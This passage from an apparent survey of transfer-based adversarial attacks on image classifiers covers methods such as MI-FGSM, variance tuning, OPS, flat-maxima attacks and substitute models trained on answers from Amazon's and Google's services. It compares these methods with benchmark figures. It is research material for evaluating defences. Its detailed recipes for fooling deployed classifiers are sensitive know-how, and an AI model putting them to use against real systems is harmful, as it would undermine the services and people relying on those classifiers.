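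PNAPA goes further and drops the gradient through the attention branch completely. It also leaves random patches out of the perturbation. Token gradient regularisation (TGR) keeps that gradient but limits its extremes. After the attention module and the fully connected network, it scales the gradient *g* and masks the entries with extreme magnitudes. In outline, the backward pass continues with

$$\tilde g = s \cdot (m \odot g)$$

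where *s* is the scaling factor and *m* is 0 for the masked entries and 1 for the rest. The idea resembles the use of SGM on CNNs, since a few very large entries could otherwise steer the perturbation towards features that only this ViT uses.

In the benchmark, TGR fools the seven undefended models other than the ViT on an average of 68.8 per cent of the images, compared with 58.8 per cent for PNAPA. ATT, which adapts the scaling to each layer and also discards some patches, reaches 72.2 per cent. It beats TGR on the transformers, but the two do about equally well on VGG-16 and MobileNet-v2. LL2S has the highest average, 85.0 per cent. It also alters the forward pass by thinning out the attention and shuffling its parallel units.

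BPA on a ResNet-50 does better against VGG-16, MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3 and Visformer, while TGR on a ViT does better against Swin and PiT. An attacker who doesn't know the target's family can craft examples on several architectures at once.

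## Changing the optimisation so that the perturbation transfers

An attacker can also change how the attack uses the gradient without changing the substitute's backward pass. Some methods average the gradient over the steps of the attack, over neighbouring images or over transformed copies of the image. Others replace the loss. Both kinds aim to keep the part of the gradient that other models share and weaken the part specific to the substitute.

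Suppose the substitute's gradient has a shared component of length 1 and, perpendicular to it, a private component of length 3. Its cosine with the shared direction is 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32. If the attacker averages 25 gradients whose private components are independent, the private component shrinks by a factor of √25, to 0.6, and the cosine rises to 0.86. With 100 gradients it reaches 0.96 and with 900 it reaches 0.995, so the later gradients add little. In a real attack every gradient comes from the same network, so part of the private component appears in all of them, and averaging can't remove that part.

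### Momentum

The momentum iterative method, MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages over the steps of the attack. It keeps a running total *g*, which starts at zero:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f'(x_t^{adv}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f'(x_t^{adv}), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1}^{adv} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left\{x_t^{adv} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1})\right\}$$

The decay factor μ is usually 1, which gives all past gradients equal weight. Dividing each gradient by its ℓ₁ norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, prevents one step with a large gradient from dominating the total.

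Here is the second step of an attack on an image with only three colour values, with μ = 1:

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running total after step 1 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient at step 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gradient divided by its ℓ₁ norm (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| New running total | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Direction of MI-FGSM's step | + | − | − |
| Direction of I-FGSM's step | + | + | − |

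I-FGSM follows the new gradient on value 2 and undoes its first step, while MI-FGSM keeps decreasing it because the earlier gradient was stronger. After two steps of 1.6/255, I-FGSM has changed only value 1, but MI-FGSM has changed values 1 and 2 by 3.2/255 each. Momentum therefore cancels gradients that keep changing sign and also produces a larger perturbation within the same budget.

Two variants compute the gradient at a point further ahead. NI-FGSM looks ahead along the whole running total, while pre-gradient momentum uses only the last gradient. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that the pre-gradient version transferred best from an Inception-v3. All three methods converged within 10 steps, and running them longer sometimes reduced transfer.

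The differences almost disappeared when Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, combined each method with the same set of image transformations. The best combinations with the three kinds of momentum reduced the targets' accuracy on the adversarial examples to 42.42, 42.45 and 42.46 per cent.

### Variance tuning

Variance tuning averages over neighbouring images instead. It defines the gradient variance at *x* as the mean gradient in a neighbourhood minus the gradient at *x* itself, and adds this to the current gradient:

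$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \in B(x)}\left[\nabla L(f'(x'), y)\right] - \nabla L(f'(x), y)$$

VMI-FGSM replaces the gradient in the momentum formula with the sum ∇*L* + *V*. If both terms refer to the same point, as in the formula that Wang and colleagues give, the gradient at *x* cancels out and only the neighbourhood mean remains. The method is then the same as averaging the gradients over several copies of the image, each with random noise added.

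Li and colleagues compared variance tuning with a plain attack that adds noise and averages the gradients. They gave the plain attack 20 backward passes per step, the same number variance tuning uses, and it transferred better. Simple averaging baselines also beat two other methods, including the penalty on interactions between pixels from Wang, Ren and colleagues. The baseline that beat the penalty dropped random patches of the perturbation and averaged the gradients. Since the penalty method also averaged gradients, this result weakens the case that reducing interactions improved transfer.

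### Transformed copies of the image

A perturbation that works only at one exact position or scale probably depends on details of the substitute. Gu and colleagues write the general remedy as maximising the average loss over random transformations *T*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[L\left(f'(T(x+\delta)), y\right)\right]$$

The best-known attacks differ mainly in their choice of *T*:

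- **DIM**, also called DI, uses random resizing and padding.
- **TIM** shifts the image. To save computation, it usually computes one gradient and blurs it with a Gaussian kernel, which approximates averaging over many small shifts.
- **SIM** multiplies all the colour values by several different factors and averages the resulting gradients.
- **Admix** adds a faint copy of an image from another class but keeps the original label.
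- **BSR** cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. Different models attend to different parts of an image, and the shuffling makes the perturbation less dependent on where the substitute looks.

The blurring shortcut has a price. Li and colleagues found that actually shifting the image worked better than blurring the gradient.

OPS, from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combines transformations with random noise and is the strongest attack of this kind in the benchmark. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current image, then draws *N*ₑ random noise patterns with maximum sizes from 0.5 to 3 times the budget. For each pattern, it draws *N*ₚ transformations from a pool that includes ordinary data augmentation, SIM's scaling, DIM's resizing, and chains of up to four operations. It computes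 a gradient for every combination, averages all the gradients and passes the result to MI-FGSM. The noise can exceed the budget because it is used only to compute gradients and is not part of the final example.

With *T* steps, the number of gradient evaluations is

$$T \cdot (N_p N_e + 1)$$

The default of 10 steps with five noise patterns and five transformations takes 260 evaluations, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM. Still with 10 steps, using 10 noise patterns and 10 transformations takes 1,010 evaluations, and using 30 of each takes 9,010. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) keeps this sampling scheme but changes the final update. It gives each colour value its own step size, which can shrink but not grow during the attack.

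Guo and colleagues justify OPS by treating a transformation followed by the substitute as a new model, so sampling transformations gives the attacker many substitutes from one model. They measure the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss, which makes any two accurate models close, including the substitute and the target. But closeness in this sense doesn't guarantee transfer, as Tramèr and colleagues showed with their linear and quadratic classifiers.

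### Flat maxima

Three attacks, RAP, PGN and MEF, seek flat maxima. Whether flatness itself explains their success is disputed, but their update rules have much in common. RAP maximises the loss at the worst point in a neighbourhood of radius ξ:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\|x'-x^{adv}\|_\infty \le \xi} L(f'(x'), y)$$

It has to search for that point repeatedly. PGN avoids the search by subtracting a penalty, λ‖∇*L*‖₂, for large gradients at random points nearby. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* reports that such a penalty substantially improves both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

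The gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are expensive, so PGN estimates them from the difference between two gradients. If *u* is the direction of the gradient at a nearby point *x′* and *h* is a small distance, the update direction becomes

$$\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{h}\right)\nabla L(x') + \frac{\lambda}{h}\,\nabla L(x' - hu)$$

When λ is smaller than *h*, this is a weighted average of the gradients at *x′* and at a point slightly downhill from it. Each sampled point requires two gradient evaluations.

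MEF gets a similar effect with one gradient computation per sampled point. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling* (Qiu, Duan and colleagues, 2024) first presented it under the name NCS. At each of 10 steps, the attack draws 20 random points around the current example, all within twice the perturbation budget. It moves each point by 0.15 times the budget in a direction that should lower the loss, computes the gradient there and averages the 20 gradients. It finds that direction without extra computation by reusing gradients from earlier steps. The simpler version moves against the previous gradient, while the final version, which transferred better, uses the difference between the last two gradients.

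Qiu and colleagues describe the goal as a high average loss with a low standard deviation, or E(*L*) − λσ(*L*), but at their published settings λ is only about 0.0006. The second term multiplies each point's gradient by 1 − λ*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations between that point's loss and the average. With 20 points, this changes a gradient's weight by less than 0.3 per cent. The attack's advantage must therefore come almost entirely from averaging gradients at points slightly downhill, a single change to the plain noise-and-average attack.

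The objective provably reduces to RAP's when it uses a single sample and the downhill search covers the whole neighbourhood, and to PGN's when the neighbourhood is small and there is no downhill move.

### Losses on intermediate features

The last layers of a classifier turn features into class scores, often in a way that is specific to one model. Feature-level attacks therefore target an earlier layer. ILA refines a finished adversarial example by enlarging the difference between its features and those of the original image.

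ILA treats all features alike, whereas FIA concentrates on those that matter for the classification. It masks random parts of the original image several times and averages the gradients with respect to the features *F* at the chosen layer. The averages become weights *w*, and the attack minimises

$$\sum_k w_k\, F_k(x^{adv})$$

If one feature has a weight of 2 and another a weight of −1, the attack lowers the first, which supports the correct class, and raises the second, which counts against it. Random masking should average out weights that depend on accidental details of the image. BFA computes its weights from images produced during an iterative attack, and its loss treats supporting and opposing features separately.

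The choice of layer affects how well an attack transfers. Zhao and colleagues tested four stages of a ResNet-50 and found that attacks using the second always transferred best, and those using the last did much worse than the others. The first stages mostly capture colours and textures, while the last may be too specific to the model.

The benefit of each method also depends on the attack it is added to. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding FIA to I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 lowered the targets' average accuracy from 87.79 to 68.48 per cent. They then replaced I-FGSM with a stronger attack that combined noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and pre-gradient momentum. This attack alone lowered accuracy to 35.70 per cent, and adding FIA raised it to 38.22. NAA, which estimates each feature's importance in another way, had been the best of these methods with I-FGSM. Averaged over ten substitutes,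 it did not improve the stronger attack either, as accuracy was 42.60 per cent with NAA and 42.42 without it. A refined version of ILA still helped slightly, lowering accuracy to 41.50 per cent. The comparison did not include BFA.

### Results under one setting

Wang and colleagues tested all these attacks in their benchmark on ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255. The transformation and feature-level attacks build on MI-FGSM unless they change the optimisation.

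| Attack | Approach | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | Baseline | 36.5% | 17.7% | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 57.9% | 37.4% | 28.1% | 14.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | Variance tuning | 70.8% | 57.3% | 53.5% | 31.9% |
| DIM | Resizing | 71.0% | 57.1% | 45.3% | 27.5% |
| TIM | Shifting | 57.9% | 38.9% | 19.0% | 15.3% |
| SIM | Scaling | 70.2% | 52.1% | 43.5% | 24.5% |
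| Admix | Mixing | 79.9% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 32.5% |
| BSR | Block shuffling | 96.8% | 90.8% | 84.7% | 54.3% |
| OPS | Noise and transformations | 98.8% | 98.7% | 96.3% | 90.6% |
| RAP | Flatness | 87.8% | 63.0% | 53.7% | 23.8% |
| PGN | Flatness | 88.7% | 85.5% | 73.6% | 50.1% |
| MEF | Flatness | 95.3% | 91.4% | 88.3% | 68.4% |
| ILA | Features | 68.7% | 33.4% | 32.1% | 12.8% |
| FIA | Features | 71.2% | 40.2% | 33.1% | 12.6% |
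| BFA | Features | 94.1% | 84.8% | 82.3% | 52.7% |

OPS fools the ViT more than six times as often as MI-FGSM, and it fools transformers nearly as often as CNNs, whereas the simpler attacks are much less successful against transformers. An attacker with one ordinary CNN can therefore fool most undefended classifiers in this test. ILA and FIA improve on MI-FGSM against VGG-16 but do slightly worse against the ViT, possibly because features from the middle of a ResNet have close counterparts in another CNN but not in a transformer.

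The table doesn't show how much computation each attack used. Wang and colleagues leave the detailed settings to their published code. They recommend that future papers report the computation used, because many recent attacks gain their advantage by computing more gradients.

### The dispute over unfair comparisons

Many newer attacks do no better than older ones in the benchmark. Wang and colleagues list 21 methods that change the gradient update after VMI-FGSM, which dates from 2021, and 10 of them have a lower average success rate than it does. Among the attacks that transform the image, they list 15 after DEM, an early extension of DIM that averages over several resizing factors. Seven of these have a lower average than DEM, and one ties with it. They conclude that some authors left out relevant baselines. Others compared image transformations only with attacks that change the gradient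 update, which tend to be weaker.

This criticism needs qualifying, because the benchmark fixes the number of steps at the usual value but not the number of gradients per step. VMI-FGSM typically computes 21 gradients per step, while AI-FGTM, one of the attacks it beats, computes one. MI-FGSM also computes one, so it is a fairer baseline, but AI-FGTM falls short of it too, averaging 36.3 per cent compared with 38.3. AdaMSI-FGM, another attack criticised in the benchmark, narrowly beats MI-FGSM, at 39.9 per cent.

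Zhao and colleagues had already shown that the number of gradients can change the ranking. They gave five attacks the same number of image copies, five per step, and ran them for 50 steps. The table compares their results with the benchmark's for the same pair of architectures, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, at the same budget:

| Attack | Benchmark | Zhao and colleagues, equal copies |
|---|---|---|
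| Admix | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| VMI-FGSM / variance tuning | 57.3% | 67.1% |
| DIM | 57.1% | 69.8% |
| SIM | 52.1% | 61.8% |
| TIM | 38.9% | 63.0% |

Admix drops from first place to last, and DIM, the oldest of the five, moves to first. DIM also led the other four with one, five and 20 copies. TIM, which used real copies here, came second in most of the tests, but not in this one.

The two studies differ in more than the number of copies. Zhao and colleagues tested each attack's core idea on its own, without momentum, whereas the benchmark adds momentum to all five. They also tested Admix without the SIM scaling it normally includes, which puts it at a disadvantage. The benchmark recommends newer ResNet weights, which are harder to fool. Even so, the benchmark's results support the main point about DIM. DEM, essentially DIM with several copies, fools the ViT on 48.2 per cent of the images, compared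 with 32.5 per cent for Admix.

Li and colleagues raised a different objection, that papers test new ideas on top of weak attacks. They searched for the best combination of existing techniques, using 10 substitutes, 5,000 images and a budget of 8/255. Adding SIM or Admix to that combination weakened the attack, raising the targets' accuracy from 42.42 per cent to 43.12 and 44.11 per cent respectively. They suspect that too many transformations at once make the images unlike anything the substitute was trained on. However, they used each technique's default settings, so better tuning might have changed the result.

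### What remains at equal cost

The same search by Li and colleagues gives the clearest evidence of progress without extra computation. Over 100 steps with one gradient evaluation each, the target models averaged 91.58 per cent accuracy against I-FGSM and 42.42 per cent against the best combination of techniques, all published in 2021 or earlier.

For more recent attacks, the evidence comes mainly from the OPS paper. Guo and colleagues crafted examples on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a ViT. The gradient counts for the first three attacks below follow from their usual settings of 10 steps and 20 samples per step:

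| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Success on the ViT |
|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | about 210 | 28.3% |
| PGN | about 400 | 32.5% |
| NCS, the first version of MEF | about 200 | 43.3% |
| OPS, 5 × 5 samples | 260 | 58.7% |
| OPS, 10 × 10 samples | 1,010 | 71.2% |
| OPS, 30 × 30 samples | 9,010 | 76.3% |

NCS does much better than VMI-FGSM with about the same computation, and better than PGN with half as much. OPS doubles VMI-FGSM's success rate with about a quarter more gradients. Computation alone can't explain gains this large. But beyond 1,010 evaluations, nine times the computation raises the success rate by only five points, as expected if averaging had already removed most of what it can.

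It is less clear how much of OPS's advantage is new. Its pool of transformations includes those of DIM and SIM, and when Guo and colleagues plotted success against running time, DIM and DEM did better than OPS at short running times. They explain that most operations in the pool are less effective than DIM's resizing, which OPS may fail to draw when it takes few samples. Their plot shows DIM at only one running time, so we can't tell from it how DIM would perform with the 26 gradients per step that OPS uses by default.

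Counting gradients is also an imperfect measure, because some attacks spend time on other operations or need so much memory that they can process only a few images at once. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) argues for comparing attacks at equal running time, since an attacker wants the most success within a given period. Faster attacks can then run for more steps, and some reached higher success rates than in the usual comparison. For attacks with momentum, however, the results of Zhao and colleagues suggest using the spare time for more copies per step, because extra steps stop helping after about 10.

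## Choosing, training and combining substitute models

Averaging many gradients from one network doesn't remove the features specific to that network. To reduce their influence further, the attacker has to improve the substitute or use several. They can download a public model, as researchers did in nearly all the experiments described so far, or train one on labels that the target returns. Training one this way requires querying the target, but it works even when nobody has published a model for the target's task.

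### Training a substitute on the target's answers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, start from a small set of example images and repeat four steps:

1. Query the target for the label of every new image in the set.
2. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labels collected so far.
3. Make a new image from each old one with the formula below.
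4. Add the new images to the set.

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_{\tilde y}(x)\right)$$

Here *ỹ* is the target's label for *x*, *F*_ỹ is the substitute's output for that class, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new images lie in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, where the attacker most needs the target's labels. The substitutes failed to learn from queries made of random noise.

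Each round doubles the set, so *n* starting images and ρ rounds take *n* · 2^ρ queries. With 100 images, that is 800 queries after three rounds and 6,400 after six. To slow this growth, Papernot and colleagues let the set double for only σ rounds, then made new images from κ randomly chosen old ones per round, which takes *n* · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. With σ = 3 and κ = 400, six rounds take 2,000 queries, and ten take 3,600 instead of 102,400. They also reversed the sign of the step at intervals, because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range. With this change, a neural substitute agreed with a neural target on 89.3 per cent of test images after nine rounds, compared with 78.0 per cent without it.

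The team tried the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained a classifier on uploaded data and returned only the labels it predicted. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, and the resulting model had 94.97 per cent accuracy. A substitute that started from 150 other MNIST digits classified only 81.2 per cent of the test digits correctly, but 84.24 per cent of the FGSM examples crafted on it fooled MetaMind's model. When the substitute started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad, its accuracy was 67.0 per cent, and 78.72 per cent of its examples still transferred.

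They repeated the test on digit classifiers trained by Amazon's and Google's services, using a neural network and a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) as substitutes:

| Queries | Amazon, neural substitute | Amazon, logistic substitute | Google, neural substitute | Google, logistic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
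| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which probably explains why a substitute of the same form needed only 800 queries. The target models were small digit classifiers on the researchers' own accounts, and each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly five times the usual limit of 16/255. The Amazon and Google models misclassified about 8 per cent of digits even without any alteration.

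Papernot and colleagues conclude that the substitute's architecture matters little, but their figures can also be read as showing that it matters more. At a budget of 0.4, examples crafted on nine architectures transferred to a locally trained target at rates from 43.5 to 75.7 per cent, and the highest rate came from a copy of the target's own architecture. The substitute's accuracy predicted transfer poorly. On traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.1 per cent accuracy transferred as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71.4 per cent.

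### Different training data and labels

Attackers who don't query the target rarely have its training images. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by training a substitute ResNet-18 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and four target networks on the other 45,000. Their attack fooled the targets on 98.4 per cent of the images on average, compared with 99.9 per cent when the substitute and the targets shared the full training set. The substitute's smaller training set probably explains the difference, since the attack also scored 98.4 per cent in a separate test with 5,000 training images.

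The success rate was 98.2 per cent when the substitute was trained on ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, but rates this close to 100 leave little room for any effect to show. On the harder ImageNet task, halving the substitute's training set to 600,000 images lowered the average success rate from 61.2 to 58.9 per cent.

An attack can also fail because the substitute and the target use different labels. If the substitute distinguishes breeds of dog and the target only has the label "dog", an attack can make the substitute classify a beagle as a terrier without changing the target's answer. Training the substitute on the target's answers avoids this, because the substitute learns the target's labels. An attacker who uses a public model as the substitute can instead craft the attack without using labels. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*,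 did this by altering an image until its features in the substitute's second-to-last layer matched those of an unrelated picture.

### Stopping the training early

The training that makes a classifier most accurate doesn't make it the best substitute. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes through the data (epochs) and saved the model after each epoch. They then used each saved model to craft adversarial examples against nine other networks. The average success rate peaked at 70.5 per cent after epoch 53 and fell to 56.7 per cent by epoch 150.

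Earlier researchers had suggested that networks learn robust features first and fragile ones later. To test this, Gubri and colleagues trained substitutes on two versions of CIFAR-10 built by Ilyas and colleagues, one meant to contain only robust features and the other only fragile ones. If the suggestion were right, examples crafted on a substitute trained on the fragile version should transfer better as it learns more of those features. Instead, transfer peaked at about the same epochs on both versions. The result for the robust version is weaker evidence, because Crawford and colleagues later concluded that networks relearn fragile features from it.

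The timing of the peak suggested that the cause was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Gubri and colleagues divided it by ten after epoch 50 and again after epoch 100, and transfer peaked within a few epochs of the first cut for all nine targets. When they moved the cut, the peak moved too, unless the cut came before training had stabilised. With no cut, transfer levelled off without peaking.

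Sharpness, or how steeply the training loss rises when the weights change, dropped abruptly at each cut and then slowly rose again. It is a property of the model, whereas the flat maxima in earlier sections concern the loss around an adversarial image. Sharpness could affect transfer because another network of the same design has different weights. If small weight changes barely affect the substitute, perturbations crafted on it may depend less on its exact weights.

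To test this directly, the researchers trained substitutes by sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\eta\|_2 \le \rho} \; L(\theta + \eta)$$

At the usual ρ of 0.05, average success on CIFAR-10 rose to 79.7 per cent. The proposed method, RFN, raised it to about 86 per cent by using a ρ of 0.4, even though the substitute became less accurate on ordinary images. RFN also removed the need to stop training early.

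On ImageNet, they compared ResNet-50 substitutes at a budget of 4/255, using only images that every target classified correctly. The last one had light adversarial training:

| Substitute | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B | Swin-S | Mean of ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 44.5% | 16.2% | 8.0% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Stopped early | 51.5% | 18.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 19.8% |
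| RFN | 85.7% | 58.2% | 20.5% | 4.0% | 8.2% | 48.7% |
| Lightly robust | 76.3% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 49.9% |

Early stopping helps much less here than on CIFAR-10. RFN is best against a second ResNet-50 and gains little against the transformers, as we would expect if flatness mainly guards against differences in weights. The lightly robust substitute is far better against the transformers, but takes about twice as much compute to train as RFN.

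### Using the whole training run

Instead of picking one moment in training, an attacker can use many. Li and colleagues save the substitute after every epoch and compute the gap between its accuracy on training images and on new ones. A large gap suggests that the model has started to memorise its training data. They discard checkpoints whose accuracy is below 60 per cent of the final level and give each of the others the weight

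$$p_t = \frac{e^{-k \cdot \text{gap}_t}}{\sum_s e^{-k \cdot \text{gap}_s}}$$

The method selects checkpoints in order of weight until their combined weight reaches 98 per cent. The weights are used only for this selection, and each step of the attack takes an unweighted average of the selected checkpoints' gradients.

With about 40 checkpoints of a ResNet-18 and I-FGSM at 16/255, the attack fooled four CNNs on 89.1 per cent of the images and four transformers on 33.3 per cent. An ordinary ensemble of two CNNs and two transformers scored 52.4 per cent on the CNNs and 37.6 per cent on the transformers. The checkpoints had the advantage of more computation, about 40 gradients per step against four. When Li and colleagues drew only four checkpoints at random for each step, they still reached 82.1 per cent on the CNNs, but 26.8 per cent on the transformers. A single training run can therefore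 replace several CNNs when the target is another CNN, but it doesn't replace a transformer in the ensemble. Checkpoints from a ResNet-18 and a small ViT together scored 91.1 per cent on the CNNs and 61.8 per cent on the transformers.

The selection rule accounts for only part of the gain. Checkpoints drawn uniformly at random reached 80.8 per cent on the CNNs and 27.8 per cent on the transformers.

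### Tuning the weights during the attack

Adversarial weight tuning (AWT), the attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning*, changes the substitute while it crafts the example and needs no training data. Before each step, it adds up the substitute's loss on the current adversarial image and on the original:

$$L_{AWT} = L(x_t^{adv}, y; \theta) + L(x, y; \theta)$$

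It moves the weights θ a short way in the direction that raises this sum, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to lower the sum from the original weights. This is sharpness-aware minimisation on one image and its altered copy. The substitute becomes slightly harder to fool, so the perturbation has to work against a model that keeps changing. After the last step, the attacker restores the original weights and moves on to the next image.

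AWT takes its image update from PGN, so PGN is the natural comparison. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, AWT fooled nine transformers on an average of 61.7 per cent of the images, against 52.9 per cent for PGN. With a ResNet-101, the averages were 69.5 and 64.9 per cent.

The accompanying theory explains less than these results might suggest. It treats the target as the substitute with a tiny change in its weights. According to the theory, a small change to the input can have the same effect as that change in weights. But two separately trained ResNets rarely have such similar weights, and changing a ResNet's weights can't turn it into a ViT, which has a different architecture.

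### Whether robust substitutes help

Three studies disagree about adversarially trained substitutes. Springer and colleagues found that a little robustness helps a lot. They took ResNet-50s trained to resist perturbations of different ℓ₂ lengths and ran a targeted attack at 16/255, with these success rates:

| Length the substitute resists | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
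| 0 (ordinary training) | 40.0% | 43.6% | 77.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 73.1% | 84.0% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

For CNN targets, success peaked when the substitute was adversarially trained on perturbations of length 0.1, and it kept falling as that length rose beyond 1. A length of 0.1 is tiny compared with the attack's perturbations, which can reach about 24. Against adversarially trained targets, success rose with the substitute's robustness. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and never trained on ImageNet's labels, is almost immune to examples crafted on the ordinary substitute but not to those crafted on the robust ones.

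Their test with matched features shows the same rise and fall. They altered an image so that its features in a substitute model matched those of another image, then compared the two images' features in VGG-16. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the substitute, the cosine similarity averaged 0.333. It rose to 0.528 with a substitute adversarially trained at 0.1 and fell back to 0.333 with one trained at 5. Springer and colleagues suggest that light adversarial training removes features that few other models use, while heavier training also removes fragile features that ordinary models share.

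Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, also found that robust substitutes transfer better. They crafted untargeted examples at 16/255 on four small architectures, each with ordinary and with adversarial training, and tested them on eight larger ones of both kinds. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack:

| Substitute | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of robust targets |
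|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.88% | 48.09% |
| Robust | 26.58% | 13.16% |

The robust targets classified only about 60 to 70 per cent of unaltered images correctly, so their low accuracy under attack is partly due to errors they also make without an attack. Robust substitutes still reduced their accuracy far more than ordinary substitutes did. The advantage of robust substitutes was only six points against ordinary targets.

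Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found the opposite for ordinary targets. They ran nine attacks on 181 models and averaged the share of images that the targets got wrong:

| Substitute | Ordinary CIFAR-10 targets | Defended CIFAR-10 targets | Ordinary ImageNet targets | Defended ImageNet targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
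| No attack | 6.0% | 12.3% | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| Ordinary | 77.4% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| Defended, of median robustness | 26.8% | 21.3% | 32.4% | 32.6% |

A defended substitute helps against defended targets but is a poor choice against ordinary ones. Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether examples crafted on more robust substitutes transfer better. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by resistance to a white-box attack, picked one from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack the other defended models. The correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5 for each of the nine attacks, and they concluded there was no clear link.

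This result doesn't contradict Springer and colleagues. With ten substitutes, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance, so the test can't rule out a moderate link. The substitutes and targets were also all defended models, whereas Springer and colleagues found their peak between ordinary training and very light robustness.

The conflict over ordinary targets probably comes from the budgets. Fenaux and colleagues attacked at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The benchmark that supplied their defended models tests robustness at the same budgets. An attacker can barely fool a defended substitute at these budgets, and so learns little from it. Crawford and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Reversing the features of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 took about 13/255 on average, more than an 8/255 budget allows.

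Awad and colleagues trained their substitutes against perturbations of only 2/255 and attacked with perturbations of 16/255. Changing every colour value by 2/255 gives an ℓ₂ length of about 3, so their training was at most about as demanding as training at 3 on Springer and colleagues' ℓ₂ scale. That could be past the strength at which transfer to CNN targets peaks, which would fit the small gain on ordinary targets.

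The results for LGV, one of the attacks in the study by Fenaux and colleagues, support this account. LGV continues to train the substitute at a high learning rate before attacking, which may undo much of the substitute's robustness. When it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 substitute, LGV made ordinary targets misclassify 95.5 per cent of the images, while the other eight attacks reached at most 32.8 per cent. Varying the training budget and the attack budget together would test the explanation directly.

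An attacker who knows nothing about the target's defences would therefore do best with a slightly robust substitute, which improves transfer to ordinary CNNs and transformers. A more robust substitute helps mainly when the target is defended and the budget is large.

### What the defender gains from secrecy

If the best substitute depends on whether the target is defended, a company might gain by keeping that secret. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose an ordinary or a defended model. For VNI-FGSM, a form of variance tuning, the target's error rates on ImageNet are:

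| Attacker's substitute | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker chooses a defended substitute and gets 36.41 per cent. If both choose in secret, neither should always make the same choice. Suppose the defender uses an ordinary model with probability *q*. The attacker's two options are equally good when

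$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

which gives *q* ≈ 0.215. The error rate is then 36.07 per cent, so secrecy saves the defender 0.34 points.

Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, secrecy helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. The calculation assumes that every input is an attack. So the trade-off in the paper's title exists, but in these experiments it is too small to be much of a reason to hide a defence.

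In the same data, the best attack using ordinary substitutes raised the error rate of the defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 percentage points, while the best attack using a defended substitute raised it by 17.19. Testing a defence only with ordinary substitutes can therefore make it look much stronger than it is.

### Averaging several substitutes

An ensemble attack crafts one perturbation against several substitutes at once. For *K* models, let *z*ₖ be the class scores (logits) of model *k* and *p*ₖ the probabilities computed from them. The attacker can average the losses, the logits or the probabilities:

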